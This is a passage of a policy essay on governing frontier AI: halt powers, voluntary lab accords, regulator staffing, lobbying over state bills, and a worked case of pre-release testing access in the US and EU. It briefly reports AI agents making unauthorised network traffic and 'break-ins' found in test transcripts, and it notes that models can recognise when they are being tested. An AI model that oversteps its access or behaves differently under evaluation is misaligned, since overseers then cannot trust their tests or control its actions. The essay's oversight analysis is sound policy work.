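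The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of the Act's other rules would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the Act would give the June method a stronger legal basis without fixing its problems.

In the meantime, the White House relies on promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September. In December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that the accord has no penalty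 for missing a deadline.

China already has something close to a licensing system. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a national technical standard for companies' own tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political, which shows that a state can use a safety test to make a model refuse whatever the government dislikes. Unlike Anthropic in June, a Chinese developer knows in advance roughly which tests it must pass, but it has much less hope of persuading a court to overrule the regulator. The rules exempt models that a company develops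 without offering them to the public, so they too largely exclude internal use.

### When a firm does not openly resist

A developer can accept every rule and still leave the regulator knowing little, often without intending to. The most common reason is that the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal oversight, observed that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. The AI Office in Brussels has the same problem because its enforcement staff is small. In June the draft Great American AI Act proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the news site TensorFeed. That is less than OpenAI's revenue for three days of 2025. Developers can also hire away a government's best testers by offering them several times their salary.

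Regulators also depend on what the company has noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Until then, even an honest report from OpenAI to a regulator would have been inaccurate, and a 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use if the developer does not know it has had an incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, which outsiders did not have, and found three break-ins, then a fourth.

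Selective disclosure is more deliberate. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that the company had tuned for conversation did well on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. Meta released a different version to the public. It had labelled the LMArena entry as experimental, but LMArena said Meta had misread the site's policy. A regulator could make the same mistake as LMArena's users and take a good result as evidence about a product it had not tested.

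Volkswagen went much further, programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it lasted. Regulators' laboratory tests missed this for years, until researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road. AI models can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to, so a regulator needs evidence from ordinary use as well as from its own tests.

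Developers can also influence a rule before it takes effect. California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the dispute over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the version she agreed to sign lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

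Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shortened review period in Trump's June order "the AI industry's latest victory".

This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, and developers sometimes point out real mistakes in a bill. But a company that got a fine reduced from $10 million to $1 million has less need to resist the law later, so its compliance is poor evidence that the state is strong.

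### Two weeks with an unreleased model

Suppose a regulator wants to spend two weeks testing a model that its developer plans to release next month, and also wants a version without safeguards. The regulator needs both versions, because testing the one without safeguards shows what the model can do, and testing the finished one shows how hard it would be for a criminal to get the model to do it.

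In the United States the case might run like this:

1. **The request.** CAISI asks for access. Two weeks fits within the 30 days that Trump's executive order suggests, but the order is voluntary. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to some models and their safeguards, which doesn't clearly include an unrestricted version.
2. **The objections.** The developer says that an unrestricted model would be dangerous if it leaked, and that two weeks could delay the launch. It can't easily say that the work is too hard, because it has probably built such a version for its own tests. It offers to let officials use the model on its premises, with its own staff present.
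3. **The legal power.** If officials reject the offer, they can demand documents, including the developer's own test results. They have no clear power to demand the model itself. They can, however, threaten a letter like Lutnick's, which would stop the release until they were satisfied.
4. **The sanction.** Refusing the request carries no legal penalty, while disobeying the letter could be a crime. A shutdown like the one in June could last longer than the tests, so the developer would do better to give access unless it expected to win quickly in court.
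5. **The checks.** A judge could examine the letter, but probably after the two weeks had passed. Nobody has published a standard that would tell the judge whether officials had asked for too much.

After the release, CAISI could put the same questions to the public model and compare the answers. A developer that lied about which model it supplied could face prosecution, since lying to federal officials about something material is a crime.

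The EU's AI Office would start with stronger legal powers. It can ask for any access that the developer gives its own employees, which should include an unrestricted version of the model that the company's safety researchers use.

The developer's best objection would be that the AI Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. The AI Office could reply that it was investigating a related model already on the market, or it could wait until release day, when the objection would largely no longer apply. The developer might also say that US export law bars it from sending weights to Brussels, and offer access through an interface instead. The AI Office would lose little by accepting, because two weeks of testing mostly requires sending prompts.

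If the developer still refused, the AI Office could begin proceedings for a fine, but the proceedings and any appeal would take far longer than two weeks. The Office could act faster by using its emergency power to keep the model off the European market, if it could show a risk of serious damage.

The American regulator could probably get its two weeks for testing sooner than the European one, by threatening the company with something much worse than a test. The European regulator would have a clearer right to the two weeks but would find it harder to enforce that right before the release. Under the SAFE AI Act, American evaluators would already be inside the company, so the dispute would only be about what they could access on their first day.

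### Powers that could also remove safeguards

Emil Michael led the Pentagon's effort to make Anthropic drop its two limits, and he is now a vice-chair of the White House task force that collects developers' safety commitments. The same official can therefore want more safeguards in one setting and fewer in another, and a law that simply lets officials decide what is safe would help him get both.

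Whether a model counts as "safe" depends on who is judging. A commander may consider a model unsafe because it might refuse an order, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives that view some legal support. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", which he presented as a matter of reliability. A future president could use the same name for very different changes.

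The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion would not help officials remove a safeguard, but it means that a verifier need not consider what might happen if the government itself used a model recklessly.

Congress could state that nothing in a new law authorises an order to weaken a safeguard. This would take little effort and be worth doing, although officials could still use the Defense Production Act or purchasing rules. The provision would also cause disputes over which changes weaken a safeguard. For instance, an order to unblock the harmless coding requests that Anthropic's June filter caught would loosen the model's restrictions but might help people who defend computer systems.

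Published standards would make abuse easier to see. The July FRONTIER text would require the regulator to propose its rules publicly and take comments before adopting them, which no official did before the June letter. Developers could then prepare, and a judge could compare an order with the rule. The usual objection is that standards age quickly. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds based on computing power missed early "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later stages of training. Ball adds that a fixed threshold will eventually catch small firms, and would regulate companies rather than individual models. The July text moves partway towards this by counting later training and considering a company's spending as well as its computing power.

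Outside assessment would take some of the judgement away from politicians. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and proposes several competing private certifiers under government supervision. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. But developers might pick the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 shopped around for good credit ratings on bad mortgages. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the FRONTIER Act's provision for revoking a verifier's licence has the same purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the simpler possibility of using government testers, who might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier developers. However, those testers would answer to the same administration that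 wants to use the models, so the choice is partly between commercial and political pressure.

A court can protect a developer only if it acts before the damage is done. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless they extend it. Congress could similarly let officials block a model immediately, but the block would expire after two weeks unless a judge had seen evidence for it. Judges already review secret surveillance requests, which answers the objection that the evidence is secret. Officials would also object that judges know little about cyber weapons, but a weak check within two weeks seems better than a thorough one after a year.

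Favouritism is harder to prevent. All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the department's Secretary at any time, and the current Secretary sent the June letter. A law could require officials to apply the same test to models of similar ability and to publish at least a summary of their reasons. The July FRONTIER text would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive certain reports, so officials of both parties would see some of the evidence.

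In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei combined several of these ideas. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. A fixed period protects developers from indefinite delay, but it can run out before the testers have finished. When Congress first required evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, it gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject one, and in 1962 it extended the limit to 180 days.

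David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies have bent regulation to their own advantage, typically by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and resident evaluators that a start-up could not. But the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply only to companies with billions in revenue and spending, and a compulsory wait would most set back whichever developer was ahead.

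Safety advocates suspect the opposite kind of capture. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the company's October draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The draft's high threshold would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June, since nobody has shown that the jailbreak put fifty lives at imminent risk. It would also protect a less careful developer if officials had good reason to fear its model but could not yet prove it was dangerous.
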